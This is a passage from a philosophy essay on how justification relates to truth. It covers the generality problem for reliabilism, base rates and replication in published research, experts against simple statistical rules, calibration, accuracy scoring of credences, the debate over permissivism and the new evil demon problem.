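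Everyday categories of belief formation are too broad. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. Very narrow categories can make a superstition count as perfectly reliable. Suppose a man counts the notches on an elm leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the leaf is from an elm because he thinks nine is the magic number for elms. If only an elm could have given him exactly that visual experience, every belief with exactly the same causes as his will be true.

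Mark Heller suggested that the context of a conversation determines the relevant type of process. Conee and Feldman reply that someone who says "She knows there's a maple tree nearby" often has no type of process in mind. A speaker may also have the wrong type in mind, for example if he thinks a friend identified a bird from a brief glimpse when she actually recognised its song. Conee and Feldman conclude that process reliabilism looks hopeless.

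Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, takes the types of belief-forming process from cognitive psychology. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from an input to an output. Looking up the answer in a table, adding repeatedly and using the method taught at school are three different algorithms for multiplying two numbers. Parameters are general psychological variables that affect how a procedure runs, such as attention or the contrast in the image on the retina. For Lyons, two beliefs come from the same type of process if they have the same algorithm and the same values for all the parameters that made a difference.

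The numerologist and a botanist use different algorithms, even if they look at the same leaf. The numerologist's algorithm would presumably give wrong answers about most other trees, so Lyons can deny that the numerologist's belief about the elm is justified. This reply seems to me the most promising. But on this view, nobody yet knows how reliable most of the relevant processes are, since psychologists have rarely measured such narrow ones.

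Another approach starts from how ordinary people classify processes. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, argues that the dispute is partly about how often people agree when they assess reliability, which is an empirical question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Martin Jönsson tested this by showing people clips of characters reaching various conclusions, and the participants tended to choose the same verbs to describe how the characters had formed their beliefs. When they rated a process as more reliable, they also tended to rate the belief as more justified. These results support Goldman's account of how people judge justification, but they don't solve the problem of the glance, because people can agree on a category that is still too broad.

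In *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, Bishop (2009) argues that every plausible theory of justification faces the same difficulty. Suppose you know that someone is highly reliable about American history, so you believe her when she says that Lincoln was the sixteenth president. Any theory should allow your knowledge of her reliability to help justify your belief. But you also formed the belief by trusting whoever was standing closest to you, which is a bad method.

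You also can't make a method relevant just by choosing it. Bishop imagines Paula, who spends an afternoon doing thousands of sums correctly and the last five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends her optimism by saying that nearly all the beliefs she formed between noon and five o'clock are true. If nobody can say why that is the wrong group of beliefs to count, nobody can appeal to a track record. Bishop's argument makes this problem a poor reason to prefer a rival theory to reliabilism, though it doesn't solve the problem for reliabilists.

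### Why the proportion of true hypotheses matters

Even a precisely specified method can produce a higher share of true beliefs in some settings than in others. For example, many scientists treat a hypothesis as supported if it passes a test of statistical significance. A test's power is the share of true hypotheses that pass, and its false-positive rate is the share of false ones that pass.

Suppose that a test has a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and that believing a hypothesis is justified if the hypothesis passes the test and unjustified if it fails. Researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. On average, 80 of the 100 true hypotheses pass, along with 45 of the 900 false ones. So 80 of the 125 hypotheses that pass are true, or 64 per cent, compared with 20 of the 875 that fail, or about 2 per cent. The next table shows how these percentages change with the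 number of true hypotheses.

| True hypotheses in 1,000 | True ones that pass | False ones that pass | Share true among those that pass | Share true among those that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% | 17% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% | 0.2% |

In the last row, most of the hypotheses that pass are false, so most of the justified beliefs there are false, and a justified belief isn't always probably true. But a hypothesis that passes is about 65 times as likely to be true as one that fails.

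Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the general formula. If R is the number of true hypotheses divided by the number of false ones, α is the false-positive rate and 1 − β is the power, then the share of true hypotheses among those that pass is

(1 − β)R / (R − βR + α).

With 100 true hypotheses and 900 false ones, R is 1/9 and the formula gives 0.64.

The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds. Passing multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by (1 − β)/α, which is 16 in this example. Failing multiplies them by β/(1 − α), or about 0.21. As long as true hypotheses pass more often than false ones, the first number is above 1 and the second below 1, so hypotheses that pass are true more often than those that fail, however few true hypotheses there are. But most of those that pass are true only if R is high enough, which in this example means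 above 1/16.

Someone who ignores the evidence can be right more often than someone who uses it. If 10 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, someone who dismisses them all without looking at any evidence is right 990 times, while someone who believes the hypotheses that pass the test and disbelieves the rest is right only about 948 times.

I think this shows that passing one test was not an adequate standard. Someone who knows that a hypothesis has only a 14 per cent chance of being true after it passes has no good reason to believe it. Requiring two independent passes would be better. On average, 6.4 of the true hypotheses and 2.5 of the false ones would pass both tests, so about 72 per cent of the accepted hypotheses would be true. Someone using this standard would be right about 994 times, four more than someone who dismissed everything. The comparative claim is safe for beliefs in the same hypotheses,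 but when people can also choose different answers, it holds only if their grounds reflect how rare the truths are.

### How often published findings hold up

Ioannidis applied his formula to real research. In one example, researchers test 100,000 gene variants with a power of 0.6, and 10 of the variants are linked to schizophrenia. About 6 true links and 5,000 false ones pass, so a link that passes has only about a 0.12 per cent chance of being real, though that is twelve times its chance before the study.

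He also allowed for bias, such as choosing which results to report after seeing them. Suppose that in the example with 100 true hypotheses, bias turns a fifth of the failures into apparent passes. The published findings would then include 84 true and 216 false hypotheses, so the share of true ones would fall from 64 to 28 per cent.

Ioannidis estimated how often positive findings are true in different kinds of study, and concluded that most published findings are false. He estimated that when a large, well-run clinical trial finds that a treatment works, and the treatment had an even chance of working beforehand, the finding is true about 85 per cent of the time. His estimate was about 20 per cent for positive findings from well-powered exploratory studies of the causes of disease.

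Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect. But they found Ioannidis's argument partly circular, because his model allows even strong studies to provide only modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied, under the same title, that his equations work with any significance threshold. That answers an objection to the formula, but his conclusion about most research still depends on estimates of bias and of the share of hypotheses that are true. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) notes that the model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false. Real effects can be anywhere from large to negligible.

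Repeating a study checks its finding more directly. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Of 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

The largest recent project in the social sciences had better results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 274 positive claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. The replications were large enough that half had at least a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect as big as the original. They produced a significant result with the same pattern as the original for 55 per cent of the claims, or 49 per cent when each paper is counted once.

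The share of the original claims that were true may be higher than the 49 per cent that replicated, because replications can miss real effects. This is more likely when an effect is smaller than the original study suggested, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Suppose that 2.5 per cent of false claims replicate by chance. If replications detect 90 per cent of real effects, a success rate of 49 per cent implies that about 53 per cent of the original claims were true. If they detect only 60 per cent, about 81 per cent were true. Replications can also differ from the original studies in ways that matter. In about 10 per cent of papers, the replication gave a significant result with the opposite pattern, which is more than chance would probably produce.

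Publication in a good journal is therefore weaker support than many readers would expect. But the project provides little evidence about whether justified beliefs are true more often than unjustified ones, because it did not include hypotheses that had failed their original tests.

### Experts and simple rules

The comparative claim is easier to test when different methods are used on the same cases. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as whether patients would recover or prisoners would reoffend. The rules did at least as well in nearly all the studies.

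Later research has mostly found the same. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared rules with experts. On average, the rules were about 10 per cent more accurate. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent.

The rules can be very simple. Bishop describes one for deciding whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days, and says that it is more reliable than doctors:

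1. If the patient's systolic blood pressure fell to 91 or below in the first 24 hours, the risk is high.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is 62 or younger, the risk is low.
3. Otherwise, the risk is high if the patient has a fast heartbeat called sinus tachycardia, and low if not.

One reason is that a rule always gives the same answer to the same facts, while an expert's judgement varies with mood, fatigue and irrelevant details. Experts can still know things that a rule leaves out. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema every week. A rule based on his habits would predict that he will go tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. But experts tend to see too many cases as exceptions.

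In the 1960s Lewis Goldberg tested how well 29 clinicians could tell from a personality test whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was neurotic or psychotic. The clinicians were right 62 per cent of the time on average, and the best of them 67 per cent. A formula that added three scores from the test and subtracted two others was right 70 per cent of the time. Tossing a coin would have been right about half the time, so the clinicians' training did help, as we would expect from the comparative claim. But a clinician who knew about the formula and ignored it would have been relying on weaker grounds than the formula gave her.

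### Confidence and accuracy

People can also have good grounds for a belief but misjudge how strong those grounds are. Psychologists call a person well calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right, so that about 70 per cent of the things she gives a 70 per cent chance turn out to be true.

In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that American weather forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. The same year, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people answering general-knowledge questions were much too confident. When they said they were certain, they were wrong roughly one time in five.

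Expertise is not enough to prevent this. In a 1981 study, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead asked doctors to estimate the chance of pneumonia in more than 1,500 patients with coughs, who then had chest X-rays. When the doctors put the chance at between 80 and 90 per cent, only about one patient in five had pneumonia. The doctors may have overlooked how few of the patients had pneumonia overall, much as someone might trust a significance test without asking how many hypotheses are true. They may also have exaggerated the risk because missing a case would be dangerous. Weather forecasters have an advantage over doctors because they find out the next day whether they were right.

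Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Someone who says every evening that there is a 3 per cent chance of rain in Cairo will be well calibrated but can't tell wet days from dry ones. A good forecaster also has to give higher chances to things that happen than to things that don't.

Researchers have tested this second ability by asking people to predict which published findings will replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* reports that two methods of collecting such predictions, for the same research programme as the 274 claims, were right 76 and 78 per cent of the time. About half of the claims replicated, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Each figure comes from the measure on which that method did best, so both may somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy.

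*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reported weaker results. In a prediction market, people trade bets on an outcome, and the price serves as a forecast. The correlation between market prices and replication outcomes was 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For average survey answers it was 0.26, which could easily be due to chance with only 28 replications. All the findings being replicated had already passed the usual tests, so to the extent that the forecasters succeeded, they were recognising differences in quality that the tests had missed.

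### Should epistemology start from these findings?

In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout argue that epistemologists should begin with findings like these instead of intuitions about cases. Like Kornblith, they object that a theory built on intuitions mostly describes the standards philosophers already have. Nobody has shown that people who follow those standards reason well, and the research on experts and simple rules suggests that standards that feel right can lead to avoidable mistakes.

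Bishop and Trout think that epistemology should help people reason better. They recommend methods that are reliable across many situations, easy to use, and aimed at important problems. On this view, a doctor who can improve her predictions by asking three quick questions should ask them, even if her own judgement seems more thoughtful. Their theory is a form of reliabilism, but it evaluates ways of reasoning and doesn't try to define justified belief.

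This differs from Goldman's aim in 1979, which was to describe ordinary standards, not improve them. A traditional epistemologist can reply that both projects are worthwhile and that advice about reasoning doesn't explain what justification is. For example, an internalist can say that the research gives the doctor new evidence. Before she learned about the rule, her own judgement may have justified her belief about a patient, and afterwards it no longer does. The findings change which beliefs are justified, but they don't settle whether this is because of her evidence or the rule's reliability.

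Another part of the reply is that people have to evaluate findings before they can start from them. About half of the papers in the 2026 project did not replicate, so people need some idea of what good evidence is to decide which psychological research to trust. Bishop and Trout can answer that researchers have compared experts with simple rules well over a hundred times, with fairly consistent results. This answer is good, but it relies on the principle that repeated results deserve more trust than a single result, and people had reason to accept that principle before psychologists compared doctors with formulas.

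The reply refutes the idea that psychology could replace the theory of justification. But a philosopher who calls a clinician's prediction justified because the clinician is experienced and careful has not shown that such predictions are usually correct.

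## Why a rational person expects rational beliefs to be more accurate

A clinician who doubts her own judgement can compare its accuracy with a formula's, because she eventually learns which patients were ill. More often, people have to form beliefs before they can check any results, but they can still work out how accurate they should expect a belief to be, given their evidence. Philosophers have mostly done this for credences, or degrees of belief, which they can score by distance from the truth.

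### Scoring a credence

If it rains, a credence of 0.7 in rain is more accurate than 0.6 and less accurate than 0.8. Philosophers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the belief is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. A credence of 0.7 in rain scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

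A person can't know in advance which penalty she will get, but she can calculate an expected penalty, the average of the possible penalties weighted by how likely each one is. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.7 in rain, the expected penalty for holding that credence is (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21, and any other credence has a higher expected penalty.

| Credence in rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty |
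|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

In general, if the evidence supports p and someone's credence is c, her expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

She can't change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the weather is. The other term is zero only if c equals p.

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, anyone with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any other particular credences. (Coherent credences obey the laws of probability, so a person's credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1.) The unsquared gap is not strictly proper. Someone with a credence of 0.7 would expect an average gap of 0.42 for her own credence but only 0.3 for a credence of 1, so she would expect to become more accurate by becoming certain, without any new evidence.

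Philosophers choose strictly proper rules partly to avoid this. Horowitz explains in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* that it seems irrational to keep your own credence while regarding some other particular credence as more accurate. But the choice of scoring rule then partly guarantees that rational people will expect their own credences to be the most accurate.

Some philosophers also doubt that these scores measure only accuracy. Horowitz (2026) tries to do without them in *Guesswork*. On her account, credences are accurate insofar as they license true guesses when someone has to choose between two propositions. A guess counts only if one option is true and the other false. Credences of 0.7 and 0.9 license the same guess about whether it will rain. Suppose, though, that the choice is between rain and drawing a red ball from an urn in which 80 of the 100 balls are red. Someone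 with a credence of 0.9 in rain will guess rain, and someone with 0.7 will guess red. If the evidence supports 0.7, there is a 0.24 chance that only "red" is true and a 0.14 chance that only "rain" is. The person whose credence fits the evidence should therefore expect to do better, even without a squared penalty.

### The rationality pill

In *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* (2015), Miriam Schoenfield imagines that Bill is on a game show where contestants bet on tomorrow's weather. The host offers him a choice of two pills. The first will give him whatever credence in rain is rational on his evidence. The second will give him a credence that he chooses himself and knows is not the rational one. If he wants to win, he should apparently take the first pill, even if he doesn't know which credence it will give him.

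On a later round, the host offers him either the credence that all his evidence supports or the one that a particular part of it supports, when Bill knows that the two differ. Again it seems that he should choose the credence that all his evidence supports. Schoenfield turns these judgements into two principles:

- RatPref: people should prefer the credences that are rational on their evidence, whatever those are, to any particular credences they know to be irrational.
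- TotPref: people should prefer the credences that their total evidence supports to those that a particular part of it supports, if they know that these differ.

"Prefer" here means prefer as a guide to action. Allan Gibbard used a theorem of Mark Schervish to show that the credences that guide action best are those with the highest expected accuracy under a strictly proper rule.

RatPref is not trivial, because people should not always prefer to have the credences they ought to have. Bill would do best with a credence of 1 in whatever is true about the rain, though it would be irrational for him to be certain either way. People also sometimes have good reason to distrust a reliable guide. A climber who knows that her thermometer goes wrong at high altitude can reasonably expect a particular temperature to be closer to the truth than whatever the thermometer shows. Schoenfield asks why nobody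 should ever treat rationality the way the climber treats her thermometer.

### The best plan to follow

One answer starts with a perfectly rational agent who knows nothing yet about the world. Schoenfield calls her Pria. She is programming a robot and wants its credences to be as accurate as possible. Her program has to assign credences to every body of evidence the robot might receive, and she can't simply choose "believe all the truths" because she doesn't know which program would achieve that. On this account, the rational credences given some evidence are those assigned by the program Pria expects to be most accurate. Schoenfield calls this rationality as the best plan to follow.

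If Pria is certain that her program is the rational one, she will make the robot certain of it too, because that gives it one more true belief. So a perfectly rational person always knows which credences her evidence supports. Suppose she knows that it supports 0.7. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, anyone with a credence of 0.7 expects 0.7 to be the most accurate, so if she could rationally expect 0.6 to be more accurate, 0.7 would not be her rational credence. RatPref therefore holds, and a similar argument supports TotPref. Bill may not know what his evidence supports, but he can work out that a perfectly rational person would take the pill, and he can do the same.

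### Evidence that one's reasoning is faulty

Schoenfield tests this account with a case adapted from Adam Elga. A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then ground control warns her that the lack of oxygen at her altitude impairs reasoning, and that pilots at that height are right about their fuel only half the time. Many philosophers think she should lower her credence to 0.5, a view called calibrationism. Others think she should still believe whatever her instruments support.

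Calibrationists can't accept that rationality is the best plan to follow. The warning has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, so Pria would program her robot to ignore it. If the dials and maps settle whether there is enough fuel, a robot that followed this program would be certain of the truth and so have a penalty of 0.

The pilot would do worse by planning to ignore the warning than by planning to have a credence of 0.5. If she ignored it, she would probably trust her own calculation, and half the time she would be certain of something false. Her expected penalty would be (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5. With a credence of 0.5, her penalty would be 0.25 whatever was in the tank.

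Schoenfield therefore describes a second account, on which the rational plan is the best one to make, given what will probably happen if someone tries to carry it out. For example, someone who always runs half an hour late and wants to leave at 10.30 should plan to leave at 10. Likewise, a stranger who would get lost on the shortcut to the station may need directions for a longer, simpler route.

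This account supports calibrationism but not TotPref. The pilot's total evidence, including the warning, supports a credence of 0.5. She should still wish she had whatever credence the instruments alone support, because she would then fly safely to Hawaii if she had enough fuel and go home if she didn't. But she can't tell which credence that is. The account also doesn't explain RatPref, and some calibrationists have to reject it.

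It has other problems. The pilot will have a credence of only 0.5 in something that her evidence logically guarantees, which arguably makes her incoherent. Or suppose someone's evidence proves that a claim is true, but she learns that God will make all her other beliefs true if she denies it. Denying the claim then looks like the best plan to make, but it hardly seems rational. Schoenfield notes that such trade-offs are a problem for accuracy-based theories in general.

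She suggests that "rational" may be ambiguous and that each plan captures one of its meanings. That seems right in the pilot's case. A passenger wants to know what the pilot should do with an impaired mind, while an accident investigator may want to know what the instruments showed.

### Why more evidence should help

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence before making a decision rather than ignore it, as Torsell (2024) puts the result in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the argument in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson published a forerunner in 1931.

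Suppose someone will choose one of several acts and can first make an observation with possible results e₁, e₂ and so on. The expected value of choosing after she looks is

the sum, over the possible results, of P(e) × (the expected value of the best act given e).

If she doesn't look, she has to choose the same act whatever the result is. Looking can't have a lower expected value, because after each result she can still choose the act she would have chosen without looking. If some result would lead her to a better act, looking has a higher expected value.

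The same reasoning applies to accuracy if we treat adopting a credence as the act. Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.7 in rain and can look at a barometer. She gives a 0.6 chance to a low reading, which would raise her credence to 0.9, and a 0.4 chance to a high one, which would lower it to 0.4. Her expected penalty after looking is

0.6 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.4 × (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.15,

compared with 0.21 if she doesn't look.

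Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected value and expects to update by conditionalization. If she updates this way, her credence in rain after seeing a low barometer reading equals her earlier credence in rain on the supposition that the reading would be low. The theorem also assumes that making the observation does not itself make her worse off or affect whether her acts succeed. Someone who would enjoy a detective novel less if she knew the ending, for example, has a reason not to look at the last page. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, argues that the general conclusion is plainly false and examines the proof's assumptions. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, relaxes one of them by extending the result to people who learn something without becoming certain of it, as when someone glimpses the barometer in poor light.

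In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that someone who wants accurate credences should expect, before the evidence arrives, that conditionalization will do better than any other way of updating. If rationality is the best plan to follow, this implies that rational people update by conditionalization. But Schoenfield points out that the result requires the person to be certain in advance that each proposition she might learn will be true if and only if it is all that she learns.

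The Monty Hall puzzle shows why it matters to update on how a fact was learned as well as on the fact itself. A prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other doors with no prize behind it, choosing at random if both are empty. He opens door 3. If the contestant updates only on the fact that the prize isn't behind door 3, her credence in door 1 will be 1/2. But if the prize is behind door 1, the host might have opened door 2 instead, and she wouldn't have learned that fact. If she updates on the fact that he opened door 3, her credence in door 1 will be 1/3, which is correct.

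These results are also about what to expect before the evidence arrives. Schoenfield argues that Good's proof doesn't show that people should still prefer the credences their total evidence supports once they have that evidence. The pilot is an example, because the warning has left her unsure what her evidence supports.

### Expecting accuracy and achieving it

Looking at the barometer can also make Alice less accurate. If the reading is low and the day stays dry, her penalty is 0.81 instead of 0.49. If the reading is high and it rains, her penalty is 0.36 instead of 0.09. She puts the chance that one of these will happen at 0.22. She should look anyway, because the likely improvements outweigh the losses.

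The 0.22 is also only her estimate. If the barometer is broken and she has no reason to suspect it, she may do worse day after day while still expecting to do better. A victim of complete deception could have the same expectations. To find out whether Alice's are realistic, someone would have to check how often she is right, as researchers have done with weather forecasters.

A more serious limit is that people with very odd credences can also expect their own credences to be more accurate than other people's. Nell has seen the sun rise every morning of her life and concludes that it is due to stop. Her credence that it will rise tomorrow is 0.01, while her neighbour's is 0.99. Nell's credences are coherent, so she expects a penalty of about 0.01 for herself and about 0.97 for her neighbour, and her neighbour expects the reverse.

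Someone who wants to call Nell irrational therefore needs a reason that doesn't come from the scoring rule. Pria can't provide one either, because the account assumes she is already rational. If she reasoned like Nell, she would program the robot to reason like Nell. Schoenfield accepts that the account doesn't define rationality in other terms.

Accuracy does provide a reason to avoid incoherent credences. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. Her total penalty under the Brier score is 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, it would be 0.32 or 0.72. The second pair dominates the first because its penalty is lower whether or not it rains. Under the Brier score, every incoherent set of credences is dominated by some coherent set, and no coherent set is dominated. Nell and her neighbour both have coherent credences, so dominance doesn't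 rule out either set.

### Does evidence permit more than one response?

Schoenfield's 2015 paper assumes for simplicity that any body of evidence makes exactly one set of credences rational, a view called uniqueness, which permissivists deny. Thorstad's *Permissive metaepistemology* gives the example of someone who glances at a slightly grey sky and forms a credence of 0.2 in rain. A credence of 0.6 would be too high and 0.05 too low, but permissivists doubt that one glance determines the rational credence any more precisely.

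In *Immoderately rational*, Horowitz (2013) challenges permissivists to explain why rationality would be worth having. She imagines a stranger who offers to alter your little brother's brain, as a birthday present, so that he will always believe what his evidence supports. This seems like a good present. If uniqueness is true, so that the evidence allows only one rational response, a rational giver can explain why, because she expects that response to be the most accurate. Extreme permissivists, who count all coherent credences as rational, can say that anyone with rational credences expects those credences to be the most accurate available.

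Horowitz thinks moderate permissivists have no such answer. Richard Pettigrew explains the problem in *How permissive is rationality?* (2021). Suppose that only credences in rain from 0.6 to 0.8 are rational. Under the Brier score, someone with a credence of 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.1601 for the irrational credence 0.81 and 0.17 for the rational credence 0.7. She therefore expects an irrational credence to be more accurate than a rational one.

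Permissivists might hope to explain the range by following William James, who thought that people could reasonably differ in how they balance believing truths against avoiding errors. This works for outright belief. If someone thinks an error is twice as bad as a true belief is good, believing has a better expected result than suspending judgement once the probability is above 2/3. If she thinks it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8. At a probability of 0.7, the first attitude favours belief and the second favours suspending judgement. But Horowitz points out that this doesn't work for credences. If the evidence supports 0.7, a credence of 0.7 has the best expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule, even though some rules penalise confident errors more heavily than others. Pettigrew suggests that attitudes to risk might instead determine the credences people start with,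 before they have any evidence. Someone who gave 60 per cent of the weight to the best possible outcome and 40 per cent to the worst could then start with a credence of 0.6.

Pettigrew also finds a difference between the rational and irrational credences in the example. Everyone in the rational range expects 0.8 to be more accurate than 0.81, and every other credence outside the range likewise has an alternative that everyone inside it expects to be more accurate. No credence inside the range has such an alternative. But Pettigrew admits that this difference matters only if we already care what rational people expect, and says that the answer from uniqueness has the same weakness.

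### Schoenfield's and Thorstad's replies

In *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality*, Schoenfield (2019) argues that uniqueness makes the value of rationality harder to explain. She imagines a village where people call a belief "rotional" if it fits the ways of forming beliefs that they think lead to accuracy, such as trusting experts. These standards leave some questions open, such as whether someone who has seen seventeen flying frogs, all with yellow bellies, should believe that all flying frogs have yellow bellies or suspend judgement.

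A missionary offers the villagers pills that will give them the uniquely rational credences. The chief asks why he should expect these to be more accurate than the rotional credences he would form himself. She replies that a perfectly rational person expects her own credences, which are the rational ones, to be the most accurate. The chief objects that if a rational person isn't certain that 0.7 is the rational credence, she can expect 0.7 to be the most accurate without expecting the rational credence to be. Similarly, someone who doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent can be certain that Superman flies without being certain that Clark Kent does. The missionary admits that rational people can be unsure which credences are rational.

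Thorstad makes the same point with a forecasting contest. Judith judges the entries without seeing the names and expects one to be the most accurate, not knowing that it came from Cleo, who uses a crystal ball. If someone asks Judith whether to trust Cleo's forecast, she should say no. Similarly, someone who asks why rational credences are valuable is asking about credences described as rational, so it isn't enough that a rational person expects her own numbers to be the most accurate.

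Thorstad adds that the defence of uniqueness is circular. Suppose a horoscope recommends one complete set of coherent credences. Anyone who has these credences will expect them to be the most accurate, but this is no reason to follow the horoscope.

These replies show that uniqueness doesn't automatically explain why rational credences should be more accurate. Schoenfield's own explanation is that to call a credence rational is just to say that it meets standards one believes lead to accuracy. Horowitz replied in 2019 that this gives permissivists too limited a link with truth, according to her summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. One difficulty is that someone who settles on a credence of 0.7 expects it to be more accurate than 0.6. As Schoenfield acknowledges, she has to set her own credence aside to keep calling 0.6 rational. Palmira, in *Permissivism and the Truth-Connection*,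 suggests that permissivists appeal to dominance instead of expected accuracy, because whether one set of credences dominates another doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. But as Nell's case shows, dominance rules out very little.

### Whether the dispute is about words

Uniqueness may also have a practical use. In *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?* (Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield 2023), Horowitz and Sinan Dogramaci argue that people call beliefs rational partly to encourage others to reason as they do. They can then trust what others tell them without rechecking all the evidence. If a teacher approves several incompatible responses to the same evidence, a student's later report will be less useful to her, because he may have reasoned in a way she no longer accepts.

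Thorstad thinks some variety is better for a community. If every researcher responds to evidence the same way, they may all abandon a promising theory after a few early failures. He concedes that in the short term people would have to do more work to decide whom to trust.

Schoenfield answers that the teacher doesn't need uniqueness. Without it, she can call some credences required, others forbidden and the rest permitted, while a teacher who accepts uniqueness can approve, disapprove or say nothing in the same cases. Schoenfield also thinks two people who disagree only about uniqueness will give the same credence to rain and trust the same witnesses, so their dispute may be merely verbal. If Schoenfield is right, settling the dispute would not help anyone show that Nell is mistaken about the sun. A village of people like Nell could approve and forbid credences in the same way, and its members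 would trust one another's forecasts.

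## Cases where justification and reliability come apart

A rational person expects her beliefs to be accurate, but she may be badly wrong. Philosophers have used this to argue that a belief can be justified even if the method that produced it is unreliable. They have also described reliable methods that seem to produce unjustified beliefs, and very probable claims that nobody seems justified in believing outright. Each kind of case challenges a different version of the truth-connection, the link between a belief's being justified and its being true or likely to be true.

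### The new evil demon problem

Descartes imagined a demon deceiving him about the whole external world, and asked how he could know that this wasn't happening. The new evil demon problem assumes that most people are not deceived and concerns someone who is. Graham describes two people in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*. Norma walks around a park, and her senses give her true beliefs about it. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but a supercomputer produces them while she floats in a vat of nutrients. Her beliefs about her surroundings are false, and she cannot find this out.

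Stewart Cohen thought of the problem as a graduate student in Arizona. Lehrer and Cohen used it in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence* (1983) against process reliabilism, Goldman's theory that justified beliefs come from reliable processes. The argument applies to Norma and Vicki as follows.

1. Norma's beliefs about her surroundings are justified.
2. Vicki has the same experiences and reasons in the same way, so her beliefs are just as justified as Norma's.
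3. The processes that produce Vicki's beliefs are unreliable in her situation.
4. Therefore, a belief can be justified even though it comes from an unreliable process.

Lehrer and Cohen support step 2 by arguing that to call a belief justified is to evaluate how well someone has pursued the goals of believing truths and avoiding errors. Vicki has pursued these goals as well as Norma has. In *Justification and truth* (1984), Cohen added that people are not responsible for circumstances they could not know about.

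Lehrer and Cohen still thought that justification was connected to truth. They held that a belief is justified only if the other things the person accepts make it probable that she is reliable about such matters. Vicki meets this condition because she accepts that her eyes work well. Ernest Sosa objected that people can know what is in front of them without having any view about their own reliability. Lehrer and Cohen replied that such people have information but not knowledge. But it is hard to believe that a small child who sees her mother in the doorway doesn't know that her mother is there.

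### Reliabilist replies

Some reliabilists reject step 2. They say that justification requires a reliable way of reaching the truth, which Vicki lacks, though they usually grant that she is rational. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*, critics answer that anyone who faults Vicki should be able to say where her reasoning goes wrong. Reliabilists can reply that she has broken a rule but has a good excuse, as others say of ordinary mistaken believers. Kent Bach suggested that Vicki herself is justified but her beliefs are not. Kvanvig and Menzel object that if a person is justified in believing something, her belief is justified too. One can consistently deny step 2, but "rational" then has to mean most of what internalists meant by "justified".

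In 1986 Goldman tried to accept step 2 by proposing that a belief is justified only if its process is reliable in "normal worlds", possible situations that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. Vision is reliable in normal worlds, so Vicki's beliefs can be justified. Goldman abandoned this proposal two years later, partly because he could not say which general beliefs counted, or whose. If people generally believed in witchcraft, normal worlds would contain witches. Cohen also suggested a counterexample in which the inhabitants of another world use clairvoyance waves to detect distant things as accurately as we detect them by light. Their beliefs seem justified, although clairvoyance is not reliable in normal worlds.

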